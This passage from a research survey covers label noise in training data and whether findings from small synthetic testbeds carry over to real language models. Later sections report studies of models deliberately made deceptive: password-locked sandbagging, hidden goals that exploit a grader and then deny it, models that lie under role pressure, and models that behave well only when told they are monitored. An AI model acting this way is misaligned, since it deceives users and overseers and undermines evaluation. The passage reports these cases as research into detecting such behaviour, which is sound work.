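| CNLCU | Picks low-loss examples, allowing for uncertainty | 0.9 points | 0.2 points |
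| Sparse regularisation | Makes the loss less sensitive to wrong labels | 0.6 points | 0.4 points |
| Data Parameter | Learns how much to rely on each example | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |
| Mixup | Blends pairs of examples | 1.1 points | 1.1 points |
| SEAL | Replaces labels with the model's averaged predictions | 3.0 points | 2.6 points |

Only Co-teaching and CNLCU lost most of their benefit, and both discard high-loss examples. Differences of a few tenths of a point between the other remedies may be due to chance.

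The two conclusions are compatible, although the evidence for the first is weak. An error that resembles the truth can do less harm and still be harder to find. Suppose a model gives the confusable label "Coloring Hair" a probability of 0.2 for the instruction about the paste, a loss of about 2.3 bits. A random label such as "Dog Grooming" might get 0.001, a loss of about 10 bits. A method that discards high-loss examples would catch the random label. To catch the confusable one, it would also have to discard every difficult but correct example with a loss of 2.3 bits. But learning the confusable label only shifts the model's boundary between two similar purposes.

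*Handling Label Noise via Instance-Level Difficulty Modeling and Dynamic Optimization* (2025) gives the same explanation for its own results, where every remedy gained less on real datasets than on artificial ones. It adds that a remedy can improve results less when the errors do less damage. The web images fit this account better than the wikiHow instructions do, because the real errors in the images were usually both less harmful and harder to remedy.

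Errors that resemble the truth can still do harm. If most workers call a certain kind of truck an automobile, a network that can recognise those trucks can learn the mistake, just as a model that sees addresses can learn source B's false rule on certain streets. This may be why the CIFAR-10 workers' errors did more damage than artificial errors with the same transition matrix.

### Errors from disagreements between annotators

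Chong, Hong and Manning (2022), in *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, added real human errors to a text dataset at a chosen rate. They used TweetNLP, a collection of tweets in which experts had marked each word's part of speech. Crowd workers had later labelled the same words, and their majority answer differed from the experts' for about 20% of them. The researchers could therefore set any error rate up to about 20% by replacing expert labels with the crowd workers' mistakes.

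They fine-tuned a pretrained language model on versions of the dataset with error rates from 0 to 20%. Its accuracy on the expert labels stayed high with uniform or class-dependent errors, but fell steadily as the rate of human errors rose. On the more challenging kinds of human error, accuracy appeared to rise when the test set contained the same kind of error, because the model had learned some of the mistakes and its answers matched the wrong test labels. A researcher without the expert labels would have concluded that the model was improving.

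Human errors were hard to filter because their losses overlapped with those of correct labels, while artificial errors had distinctly high losses. Chong and colleagues found a similar overlap for errors that workers confirmed in IMDB, a collection of film reviews. The overlap was only partial, so ranking labels by the model's loss still found errors much better than earlier methods did. High loss is therefore useful for choosing which labels a person should check, but unreliable for deleting labels automatically.

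### Wrong answers in reinforcement learning

More recent work studies the same question in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a language model attempts problems and receives a reward when its answer matches a stored one. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) randomly rewarded wrong answers 10% of the time and withheld rewards from right answers 20% of the time. Two corrections based on these rates brought the models' performance close to that of models trained with correct rewards.

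Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, object that real mistakes depend on the question and that nobody knows their rates in advance. They replaced half of the stored answers to mathematics problems with wrong answers from a language model. Five improved training methods, including one of the two corrections, did about as well as the basic method. All of them scored more than 3 points lower than training on correct answers did.

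Zhu and Kang also found that some artificial errors were actually correct answers. An earlier study had trained a model on answers that were supposedly all wrong and reported accuracy within 5% of that from training on correct ones. Zhu and Kang examined 20 of those answers and found that eight were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the checking program had failed to recognise a correct answer in a different format. After a fuller check, they removed about 16% of the dataset. A model trained on the rest scored 9 points below one trained on correct answers, and no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in the required format.

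The test of real errors used BIRD, a collection of questions paired with database queries. For each of 600 examples, one researcher corrected any errors and another verified the result. 62% of the examples needed a change. Five models trained on the original queries were 5% to 12% less accurate than the same models trained on the corrected ones, which is good evidence that the real errors lowered accuracy. To learn whether artificial errors would have lowered it as much, a researcher would need a third version of the 600 examples, with artificial errors at the same rate.

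### When a model supplies the labels

A designer who can't afford human labels may use a model's labels instead. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio, 2026) tested this substitute on soft labels, which give a probability for each possible answer. The study used handwritten digits from MNIST and artificial digits made by blending two real ones. A classifier had labeled the artificial digits.

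The researchers asked 480 people to answer "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each of the ten possible digits, with about six people per image. The most common human answer differed from the original label for about 3% of the MNIST images and about 33% of the artificial ones. The artificial images were ambiguous by design, so we can infer little from the 33% figure about model-made labels for ordinary images.

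Models learned the classifier's labels easily. On artificial digits that people disagreed about, a small image network trained on the classifier's labels matched them 88% of the time, while networks trained on human labels matched those labels less than 60% of the time. The high score only shows that one network can learn another's labeling patterns. Pavlovic and colleagues examined confidence during training and found that models trained on human soft labels tended to be less certain where people were less certain. Models trained on the classifier's labels did not show this pattern.

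Language models can also write text to fit labels chosen beforehand. In *A Controlled Synthetic Benchmark for Educational Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, Aperstein and Apartsin (2026) created 10,000 artificial course reviews this way. For each review, a program chose one to three topics, such as workload or exam fairness, and an attitude toward each. It chose the course, the student's background and the writing style separately, so that style would not give the labels away. A language model then wrote the review, but it sometimes failed to express a label it had been given, which is also a label error.

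The researchers first checked that a model could learn more from the labels than their frequencies. They shuffled the labels among the reviews, which keeps the frequencies but removes the connection to the text. The F1 score for detecting topics fell from 0.276 to 0.182, about the null value. With the original labels, the score rose from 0.183 to 0.285 as the training set grew. Most of the 0.276 therefore comes from label frequencies, which a reader could not tell without these controls.

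They then tested the models on real student feedback. On one collection, a model trained only on artificial reviews reached an F1 of about 0.40, roughly 52% of the 0.767 reached by a model trained on real reviews. On another collection, the share was about 60%. These percentages may overstate how useful the artificial reviews are, because a model that has learned nothing from the text can still score above zero by naming common topics. Training on artificial reviews first and real ones afterwards gave an F1 of 0.784 on the first collection, slightly better than real reviews alone, and made almost no difference on the second.

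### Matching artificial errors to real ones

A designer who wants her results to apply to real raters should first measure their errors. She needs a random sample of their labels and people who can check them reliably. If she checks only the labels that raters disagree about, she will miss the mistakes they all make, which are the ones a model is most likely to learn.

Checkers also make mistakes. Suppose that raters get 10% of yes-or-no questions wrong and checkers, independently, get 5% wrong. They will disagree on 14% of the questions, and the checker will be wrong in almost a third of those cases. When Chong and colleagues repeated an earlier checking procedure, they found that some paid workers were answering carelessly or dishonestly. Extra safeguards raised agreement on film reviews from 0.13 to 0.46, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

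If 80 of the 400 labels she checks are wrong, she knows the error rate to within about 4 percentage points. But ten occupations can be mistaken for one another in 90 ways, so she would have fewer than one example of each mistake on average. She would have to check more labels or combine similar occupations before fitting a transition matrix.

Some researchers fit the matrix to a classifier's mistakes instead. In *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026), the probability that an image of class *a* receives the wrong label *b* is

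η exp(*T*ₐᵦ) / Σ exp(*T*ₐₖ),

where η is the error rate, *T* is the classifier's confusion matrix, and the sum covers every wrong class *k*. The result depends heavily on the units of *T*. If its entries are proportions, a class that the classifier confuses with *a* 30% of the time is only 1.35 times as likely to be chosen as one it never confuses with *a*, so the errors are nearly uniform. If the entries are counts, ten extra confusions make a class about 22,000 times as likely. In either case, the errors depend on the class and not on the individual image.

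Gu, Masotto and colleagues (2021), in *An Instance-Dependent Simulation Framework for Learning with Label Noise*, offer a way to include the individual image. They train several imperfect "rater models" on part of the correctly labelled data, then use their predictions as labels for the rest. The designer can make a rater worse by giving it less training or a smaller network. They compared the results with about 50 human labels for each of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, after increasing the share of human errors to match the artificial rates. For each image, they measured

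½ Σ |human share − artificial share|

over the ten possible labels, then averaged over the images. If 80% of people say "cat" and 20% say "dog", while every rater model says "cat", the distance is 0.2.

At an error rate of 13%, the average distance from the human labels was 0.207 for uniform errors, 0.196 for class-dependent errors and 0.180 for the rater models. At 52%, it was 0.787, 0.766 and 0.742. The rater models were slightly closer to the human labels than the other two at both rates. Even a perfect imitation would show some distance, because each artificial dataset had only ten labels per image. A designer with enough human labels can estimate this remaining distance by drawing two samples of ten labels and measuring the distance between them.

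The choice of error generator affects later results. Gu and colleagues found that, at the same error rate, errors from rater models were usually harder to overcome than random errors on two-class tasks and easier on tasks with more classes. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) reports that ten remedies all did well with 20% uniform errors and all collapsed with 90% image-dependent errors, which were also artificial. With 90% of labels wrong, however, the correct label may no longer be the most common one. The rater and student should be different kinds of model, since one network's errors may be unusually easy for a similar network to learn.

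Before training, a researcher should check a sample of the generated errors to make sure they are wrong. She should then run the key comparison with real errors, fitted errors and uniform errors, keeping the questions, error rate and number of examples the same. She should also add a run with correct labels, and she has to score every run against checked answers.

The designer of the invented town can recruit real raters. She could write a short description of each resident's working day and pay people to name the occupation. She would still have the correct answers from the generator, but the mistakes would be human. She could use the raters' answers as source B's statements, then replace their mistakes with fitted errors in one version and uniform errors in another, and measure how often the model follows B when B is wrong in each case. If the fitted errors give the same result as the human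 ones and the uniform errors don't, she can use fitted errors in the rest of her experiments on that question. If neither matches, she can look for the descriptions on which the models differ most, since those are likely to show what the generator has left out.

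## Testing whether results hold in real language models

The model in a testbed is still artificial, even when the data includes human errors. Suppose a small transformer trained on reports about the town learns to follow source A over source B. Someone building a search assistant would want to know whether a large language model would do the same. The evidence she needs depends on what she hopes will carry over to the larger model.

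A researcher may want to know whether a behaviour found in a synthetic testbed, such as following the more reliable source when two disagree, also appears in a real language model. To test this, she needs only the real model's answers to questions with and without each source's statement.

A mechanism is the computation inside a model that produces a behaviour. Two models can give the same answers through different computations, so a researcher testing whether a mechanism holds in a real language model has to intervene on that model's activations as well as compare its answers with the synthetic model's.

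A researcher may also want to know whether a ranking of methods on her small models holds on real ones. If one lie detector beats another on the small models, she has to compare them on many real models, because any single one may happen to suit either detector.

Part of a result can carry over to real language models without the rest. Ravfogel and colleagues found that the loss of confidence after false statements carried over to Llama 3 8B, but they found no sign that the role of normalisation carried over to Pythia.

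### When a finding about one model applies to another

Interpretability researchers usually study one or two models and hope their findings apply to many. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, argues that they have no clear principles for deciding when this generalization is justified. He describes a trained model by its architecture, initial weights and training data. Changing any of these could change the mechanism the model learns, and a testbed model usually differs from a deployed one in all three. Researchers also cannot draw a random sample of language models, because companies and laboratories train the available ones for their own purposes.

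It is also unclear what would count as the same mechanism. The order of the attention heads within a layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect the third head of layer 4 to do the same job in two models. Trott proposes five ways in which mechanisms might correspond. The examples in the last column apply them to the four-token world:

| Correspondence | What the two models share | Example |
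|---|---|---|
| Functional | Components that do the same job | Both check whether the first pair is true |
| Positional | The depth at which this happens | Both do it in the middle layers |
| Developmental | The point in training at which it appears | Both develop it only after memorising the facts |
| Relational | How the component connects to others | In both, a later component copies the result to the next subject |
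| Configurational | The geometry of the weights or activations | In both, a subject and its correct attribute nearly cancel |

Trott treats function as the minimum standard. The other four criteria are optional, but if two models also match on them, they are less likely to be producing the same result in different ways.

Trott tried two of the five on a very simple component, the attention head that attends mainly to the preceding token. EleutherAI has released nine training runs with different random starts for each of several Pythia sizes. Trott used the sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters and tested each run at 16 checkpoints, measuring how strongly every head attended to the preceding token in ten English stories. Heads of this kind appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens, in all four sizes. In larger models, they appeared slightly earlier and became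 more selective. Their location was much less consistent than their timing. Even among runs of the smallest model, the strongest head was sometimes in layer 3 and sometimes in layer 4.

A researcher who studied only one run could therefore have predicted when such heads would appear in the others, but not where. Trott also reports that the heads' development over training correlated at 0.99 on average between runs of the same size and 0.95 between sizes. These correlations are less impressive than the shared starting point, because any two curves that stay low and then rise at about the same time will be highly correlated.

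All 36 runs used the same training data, so the experiment doesn't test whether findings carry over between models trained on different data, which is what matters most for a testbed. Trott deliberately chose an easy case because findings that didn't carry over between near-identical models would be unlikely to carry over between less similar ones. He also concedes that he measured where the heads attend and not what they contribute to the model's predictions, so by his own standard he has not yet shown that the heads correspond in function.

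### Conflicting facts about invented and real subjects

Pham and colleagues came closer to testing what the activations do, by changing them and counting how often the model's answer changed. They trained four pretrained models, with 1 to 4 billion parameters, on their contradictory biographies of invented people. They then repeated the experiment with DynamicQA, a collection of facts about real subjects. For each dataset, they also trained a copy of each model without the contradictory texts.

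The conflict appeared in similar layers in both. In GPT-2 XL, confidence in the answer rose at the same rate in the clean and conflicted copies until layer 40 of 48, then kept rising in the clean copy and fell in the conflicted one. The other models showed the same pattern. Interventions worked best at some of the last few layers for both invented and real subjects.

The gap in the interventions' success, mentioned earlier for OPT-2.7B, appeared in all four models. One intervention copies activations at a single layer from the clean model into the conflicted one. Another, JUICE, runs the model twice. It records the attention heads that contribute most to the desired answer on the first run and makes their contribution five times stronger on the second. The table shows how often each switched the model's answer to the other fact:

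| Model | One layer, invented | One layer, real | JUICE, invented | JUICE, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 21% | 14% | 96% | 78% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 62% | 43% | 92% | 57% |
| OPT-2.7B | 67% | 30% | 99% | 68% |
| Qwen3 4B | 59% | 27% | 84% | 48% |

Pham and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the greater number of heads that specialise in one fact when the conflict is synthetic, but this difference varies a lot between models. OPT-2.7B had about twice as many specialised heads per conflict for invented people as for real subjects (13.9 and 7.1), while GPT-2 XL had only a quarter more (13.4 and 10.6). The scoring may also contribute to the gap. The researchers checked only the first token of the answer for invented people but the whole answer for real subjects, so an intervention that produced the right beginning and the wrong ending could succeed on the synthetic dataset and fail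 on the real one.

The conflicts about real subjects were also artificial. The researchers created them by replacing a fact in a text with a false alternative and training the model on both versions. During pretraining, a model might see one date for a battle in thousands of documents and another date in a few, over many months of training data. Pham and colleagues acknowledge that their conflicts may differ from such natural ones.

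Although the success rates fell, the ranking of methods mostly stayed the same. Three of the head-level methods were run on both datasets: JUICE, copying heads from the clean model, and switching heads off. They ranked in the same order for invented and real subjects in three of the four models. In Qwen3 4B, copying beat JUICE on invented people but lost to it on real subjects. With interventions restricted to specialised heads, JUICE came first in every model on both datasets.

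To look for a general circuit that settles all kinds of conflict, they also selected the heads that mattered in at least half of the cases. Copying only those heads switched between 5% and 52% of answers about invented people and between 3% and 29% of those about real subjects. They suggest that each fact has its own circuit and that the model gives whichever answer has the stronger signal. Their search was too coarse to rule out a shared circuit, but a shared circuit found in a small model may still be absent from a larger model.

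### Carrying a correctness direction between models

A more direct way to test whether two models share a representation is to find it in one and use it in the other. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) does this with 11 language models from five families, ranging from 1 to 72 billion parameters. Each model can supply a direction to each of the other ten, which gives 110 ordered pairs.

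The researchers first found a correctness direction in the source model by subtracting its average activations for wrong answers from those for right answers, using 50 labelled questions. They then ran the same unlabelled prompts through both models and fitted a linear map from the source's activations to the target's. Finally, they passed the labelled activations through this map, recomputed the direction in the target's activation space, and used it to choose among the target's candidate answers. They needed labels from the target only to score the result.

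The score is the share of the gap recovered, as in the study of quirky models. Here the gap runs from the target's accuracy without any direction (the floor) to its accuracy with its own direction (the ceiling).

Recovery depended heavily on which prompts they had used to fit the map. ARC is a set of school science questions:

| Prompts used to fit the map | Recovery on ARC | Recovery on TruthfulQA |
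|---|---|---|
| 5,400 ordinary questions | 16% | 77% |
| The same, plus questions with candidate answers from both datasets | 88% | 98% |
| The same, plus similar prompts from other datasets | 73% | 82% |
| GSM8K mathematics problems only | −66% | 15% |

A negative figure means the carried direction did worse than using no direction. The ARC results cover nine target models instead of eleven because the two smallest models' own directions did not improve accuracy by the required five points.

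The ARC figure in the first row is low even though the ordinary questions included 600 from ARC. Those prompts contained only questions, while the correctness direction is applied to a question followed by a candidate answer. Matching the subject matter was not enough because the map had never been fitted to text in that format.

Armstrong and colleagues explain such failures with a coverage score, *c*, which measures how much of a direction lies where the map's training data varied. It runs from 0 to 1 and needs no labels from the target. If the two models correspond linearly on the relevant prompts, the angle θ between the expected carried direction and the target's own satisfies

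sin θ ≤ κ√(1 − *c*²),

where κ depends on the pair of models and is at least 1. On ARC, average coverage was 0.58 with ordinary questions and 0.83 with the added prompts. In the best case, when κ is 1, these values allow errors of up to about 55 and 34 degrees. Coverage also tracked recovery in practice, with a rank correlation of about 0.7 on both ARC and TruthfulQA across all the maps and pairs. It was no help in choosing between source models when the map's prompts stayed the same.

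Labels from another model can be more useful than unlabelled data from the target. When the researchers instead used the direction along which the target's own activations varied most, they recovered 86% of the improvement on TruthfulQA, but on ARC they did worse than with no direction. This fits Canavan and colleagues' finding that unsupervised methods often pick up a prominent feature other than truth.

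These results are good evidence that quite different models represent correctness in corresponding ways. They don't show that the models use this representation, because the researchers only read the correctness direction and never used it to change an answer. The evidence is stronger for a refusal direction, which they added to the target model's activations to make it refuse harmless requests. The direction carried over from another model had 54% of the effect of the target's own refusal direction with the general map, and 102% after they added prompts of the relevant kind.

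The method can't link the four-token world to Llama, because it needs prompts that both models can process. A transformer trained from scratch on English statements could be a source, but all 11 models in the study had ordinary pretraining and at least a billion parameters. Anyone who tries this should fit the map on true and false statements in the format they plan to test, and calculate the coverage score before testing transfer. If coverage is low, a failed transfer is only weak evidence against a shared representation of truth.

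### How training changes what a method can read

Researchers often rank detection methods by testing them on model organisms, which are models with a deliberately planted trait, because they can score a method only if they know what it should find. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the way researchers plant a trait affects how easily others can find it.

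They planted three harmless traits in OLMo 2 1B, a small language model with public training data. One set of models believed eight false facts about baking cakes, one favoured Italian dishes whenever food came up, and one mentioned submarines in any discussion of the military. The researchers planted each trait in seven ways:

- **Transcripts.** The model trains on example conversations that show the trait, either alone or mixed with an equal amount of unrelated data.
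- **Documents.** It trains on invented news articles, advertisements and similar texts that convey the trait indirectly, again with or without unrelated data.
- **Preferences.** It trains on pairs of answers in which the preferred one shows the trait, with or without unrelated data. This method is called direct preference optimisation, or DPO.
- **Integrated preferences.** The researchers rerun the DPO stage of OLMo's original training after altering part of its data to fit the trait.

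The last is the most realistic, because a developer's model would acquire an unwanted trait during ordinary training rather than in a separate session afterwards. The researchers repeated the experiment with Gemma 3 1B and trained further copies to check particular results, for a total of 61 models. They also produced 96 "students" by distillation, in which a clean model trains on the responses of a model that has the trait.

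A model that mentions submarines more often is easier to detect, however it was trained, so the researchers adjusted the training until the different versions of each trait appeared about equally often on relevant prompts. Nearly all had rates within six percentage points of the integrated version's. On unrelated prompts, the trained models showed the trait 0.14% of the time on average. The researchers also asked a language model to guess the trait from ordinary responses. It did moderately well on the OLMo submarine models trained on documents, so the researchers left those models out of the main results.

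They then tried to read the traits with four methods. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Activation steering takes the average difference between the altered model's activations and the original's, then adds it to the activations while the model answers unrelated prompts, which may reveal the trait. The logit lens converts activations at intermediate layers into words, and the Jacobian lens does the same but corrects for how representations change between layers.

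Activation oracles gave the clearest results. These are the average rates at which an investigator that did not know the trait identified it from the oracle's answers:

| How the model acquired the trait | Trait identified |
|---|---|
| Direct training, all methods | 41.1% |
| Direct training, integrated preferences only | 10.8% |
| Distillation, all teachers | 16.3% |
| Distillation from a teacher trained on transcripts | 28.9% |
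| Distillation from a teacher trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Distillation from a teacher trained on preferences afterwards | 6.0% |
| Distillation from a teacher trained on integrated preferences | 4.8% |

The integrated version was also the hardest or second hardest to read by steering for almost every trait and base model. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that ordinary fine-tuning data leaves a trace of its unnatural style in the model. A student would not pick up this trace, because the student learns from its teacher's normal responses. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. Every student had a different base model from its teacher, so the experiment doesn't show how hard a student would be to read if they shared a base model.

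Other changes had less predictable effects. Mixing in unrelated data clearly changed the oracles' accuracy in four of eight comparisons, lowering it in two and raising it in two, and left it about the same in the other four, whereas an earlier study by Minder and colleagues found that even a little unrelated data reliably made traits harder to read. Writing the submarine data with a language model, instead of taking it from existing datasets, generally made the trait harder to read, even though the models showed it just as often.

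Apart from the integrated version's low scores, the ranking of the training methods by how easy the trait was to read depended on the trait, the reading method and sometimes the base model. Random variation in training probably doesn't explain this, because the scores hardly changed when the researchers reshuffled the training data and trained the cake models again. But the cake trait was hard to read in most versions, so its scores had less room to vary. Repeating the check with a trait that was easier to read would be more convincing.

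### What this implies for rankings

The study's four reading methods respond differently to the same change in training. For the Italian food trait, the integrated version was among the hardest to read with an activation oracle but not with the logit lens. The study can't show which method is best, because it ranks ways of training a model and the methods' scores don't have a common scale. The oracles are scored by their rate of correct identification, steering by a grade from 1 to 5, and the two lenses by the probability they give to relevant words.

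This is enough to make a ranking of detectors unreliable if it comes from only one kind of model. Suppose detector X has an AUROC of 0.90 on models trained on transcripts and 0.55 on distilled ones, while detector Y has 0.80 and 0.70. A researcher who tests only one kind will recommend X or Y depending on which kind she tests, and training more models the same way won't show her that the ranking reverses on the other kind.

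The traits were harmless and the models had only a billion parameters, so the figures may not apply to a large model with a hidden, dangerous goal. Szablewski and colleagues also altered only the preference stage of training. They expect traits acquired earlier, such as during pretraining, to be even harder to detect.

Most of the better results also required a clean copy of the model for comparison, which an auditor of a commercial model may not have. The oracles' accuracy on the Italian food models varied a great deal between training methods when a clean copy was used, but was roughly constant without one.

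### Models that are dishonest for different reasons

Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, compared methods on five kinds of dishonest model at the AI company Anthropic. Two of the five involve no planted trait:

| Setting | What the model does | Fine-tuned to do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Harm pressure | Answers wrongly when the user hints at a harmful purpose | No |
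| MASK | Lies when its assigned role gives it a reason to | No |
| Password lock | Gets mathematics problems wrong unless the prompt contains a password | Yes |
| Secret constraint | Follows an instruction written in a cipher, then denies knowing of it | Yes |
| Hidden goal | Exploits the biases of the system that grades it, then denies doing so | Yes |

The researchers allowed no labelled examples from these settings, reasoning that nobody would have them in the cases that matter. Without any intervention, the models were honest 27% of the time. Fine-tuning them to answer honestly when a prompt encouraged deception raised this to 52%, and adding a prompt to be honest raised it to 65%.

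Any further training might make a fine-tuned model forget how to lie. To check this, the researchers also fine-tuned the models on unrelated data such as code, and this had a clearly smaller effect.

To detect lies, the researchers showed the model its own transcript and asked whether it contained false statements. This method had an average AUROC of 0.82, and using the honesty-trained version of the model as the judge raised it to 0.88. Steering did little better than guessing, at 0.54. Linear probes did poorly in the first two settings tested, so the researchers dropped them.

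Several of these rankings depend on the setting. Adding random noise to the activations worked very well on the password-locked model but generally didn't help elsewhere. A researcher who tested only that model would have thought adding noise was one of the best methods. Under harm pressure, the best lie detector was an internal feature of Claude Haiku 3.5 that marks correct multiple-choice answers. It classified every case correctly, although other methods that read activations did badly.

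The success of simply asking may also depend on how the models were built. Wang and colleagues trained three of them to lie but did not train them to defend the lie when later asked to judge it, and they note that they made little effort to create consistent liars. A model that consistently defended its lies might defeat the method. They were also unsure whether the password-locked model knew that its answers were wrong. When they had it write the user's next message, it claimed there was an error after 77% of wrong answers but also after 40% of correct ones.

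Even the settings without fine-tuning are partly artificial. Claude often refused to answer harmful questions, so the researchers got it to choose an option by forcing each response to begin with an opening bracket. They kept only the questions that Claude answered correctly without the hint of harm and incorrectly with it. They accept that such stylised cases limit how widely their results apply.

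Another researcher was more critical of the model organism testbed he helped build. His group made models that behaved well only when a line in the prompt told them they were being monitored. The group's detectors did well on some of these models and little better than chance on others. He judged the models "too toy" for the results to carry over to current systems, let alone more powerful ones, but he still recommends the approach if the models are more capable and much more varied.

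### What models do with good and bad sources

Behaviour is the easiest of the three to check, since checking it doesn't require access to a model's activations. *The SMeL Test* gave language models documents from sources of different quality and told them to ignore the untrustworthy ones. The models, which include GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7, date from 2025 or earlier, so the error rates may not apply to newer models.

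In one task, the only relevant document was fiction or came from another poor source, and the model was supposed to say it didn't know. Every model instead repeated the document's claim more than 35% of the time, and most did so almost always. In a second task, a good source and a poor one gave slightly different figures. Models did much better on this task, especially those that write out their reasoning before answering. The same models could correctly state which sources were better, so ignorance of the sources' reputations doesn't explain their mistakes.

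The town example may explain why the first task was harder. If only B has described someone, B's answer has a 60% chance of being right, and each of the nine other occupations has a chance of about 4%. Even if B were right only 20% of the time, its answer would be more than twice as likely as any other. A model that always gives the most probable answer will therefore repeat a lone source as long as the source is better than guessing. It will also choose the better source when two disagree, so it can fail the first task and pass the second without misjudging any source.

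A test of abstention has to penalize wrong answers. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one and "unknown" scores zero, the model should answer only when it is more than 50% sure. So it should repeat B's answer when B is 60% reliable and abstain when B is 40% reliable.

These results agree only partly with the experiments on source tags. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that models absorb more from a source with a reliable record but also absorb some of what an unreliable source says, and the SMeL models behaved similarly. But larger SMeL models were mostly no better at discriminating between sources than smaller ones in the same family, even though the effect of the tags grew with model size. Gemma 3 27B was meaningfully better than the 4B version only when the poor document had no known author, and Llama 3 70B was arguably worse than the 8B version.

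The comparison is loose, because the tags affected what a model learned during training, while the SMeL documents were in the prompt. The tags were also random strings, whereas a model may have read thousands of comments on the reliability of 4chan. A closer test would teach a model how reliable a tag is during fine-tuning and then put new statements with that tag in the prompt.

The benchmark includes a small transfer test. For the task with conflicting sources, its designers also used 413 pairs of real news articles from the same collection in which Verma found that publishers gave away the answers. They inserted an invented detail, such as the colour of someone's shirt, into both articles, but made it different in each. Models made more errors than on the synthetic documents, perhaps because two news articles resemble each other more than an encyclopaedia resembles a forum. Models that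 had done better on the synthetic documents still tended to do better on the news articles.

Pham and colleagues saw much the same pattern, with lower success rates on real subjects but a similar ranking of methods. Both studies tested the same or similarly trained models on artificial and then real material. Szablewski and colleagues kept the material the same but changed the training, and the ranking did not hold. Three studies are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that a ranking is more likely to hold when the questions change than when the training does.

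### Whether small models are worth testing first

Small models are useful because a single example can prove that something is possible. A one-layer transformer that separates true statements from false ones shows that a model trained only to predict text can learn to do so, whatever larger models do. Small models also help researchers decide what to look for in language models. Ravfogel and colleagues measured a language model's uncertainty after false statements because their theory predicted that it would rise, and the prediction could have been wrong.

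The case against synthetic testbeds is that they lack most of what makes current systems behave as they do. Their small transformers, which complete short strings, don't have the preferences about sources that a language model gets from pretraining. They also lack a language model's scale, which strengthened the effect of reliable tags. And they get nothing comparable to the reinforcement learning that developers now use to teach models to reason before they answer, which seems to change how models handle conflicting sources.

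These gaps weaken negative results most. If a small model fails to learn which source to trust, a larger one might still succeed. A positive result shows that a mechanism is possible, but the mechanism may be rare in large models. They train on data with many more patterns and may learn another way to make the same predictions.

A designer can help establish whether a testbed result applies to real language models by identifying what caused the mechanism in the testbed and checking whether real training data has the same feature. Ravfogel and colleagues did this when they looked for clusters of false statements in real text.

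### A transfer protocol

A researcher who looks at a real model before deciding what would count as success can nearly always find some resemblance to her testbed. She can guard against this by setting the criteria before she runs the test. Suppose a small model trained on the town, with some confirmed occupations, follows A over B in new disagreements, and she wants to know whether language models do the same.

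1. **State the claim.** Hers is about behaviour: after training on confirmed answers that favour one source, a model will follow that source more often when the two disagree about someone new. She should not describe it as a claim about mechanism unless she plans to change activations.

2. **Write down a number and a way to fail.** She might predict that each of five model families will follow A at least 10 percentage points more often than B, and that the difference will be under 2 points when the confirmed answers favour neither source. If either prediction is wrong, she will report that the result did not transfer. She should give a dated copy to a colleague or put it in a public registry.

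3. **Check that the test can work.** The people must be new to the model, the source names must be random, and the model must be able to recall occupations from its training documents.

4. **Add the missing parts one at a time.** She can start with a small pretrained model, then use a larger one from the same family, then a version that has had reinforcement learning. OLMo is useful here because its training data and pipeline are public. If the effect disappears between two steps, she knows which change to investigate.

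5. **For a mechanism, predict the effect of an intervention.** She should name the layers and the direction of the change in advance, and compare it with a random change that disturbs unrelated text equally. If she expects only the function to carry over, she should say so, and not count a different location as a failure.

6. **For a ranking, vary how the models acquired the trait.** She should include integrated and distilled models, match how strongly each version shows the trait, and fix the detectors' settings beforehand. Each training method then counts as one observation, however many copies she trains. If two detectors were equally good, a particular one would win on all of three independent methods one time in eight, but on at least nine of ten only about one time in a hundred.

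7. **Make a new prediction after a failure.** She can revise the testbed until it reproduces what the real models did, for example by giving the sources reputations before the experiment begins. Since she will have adjusted it to fit those models, she then has to test it on others that she has not yet examined.
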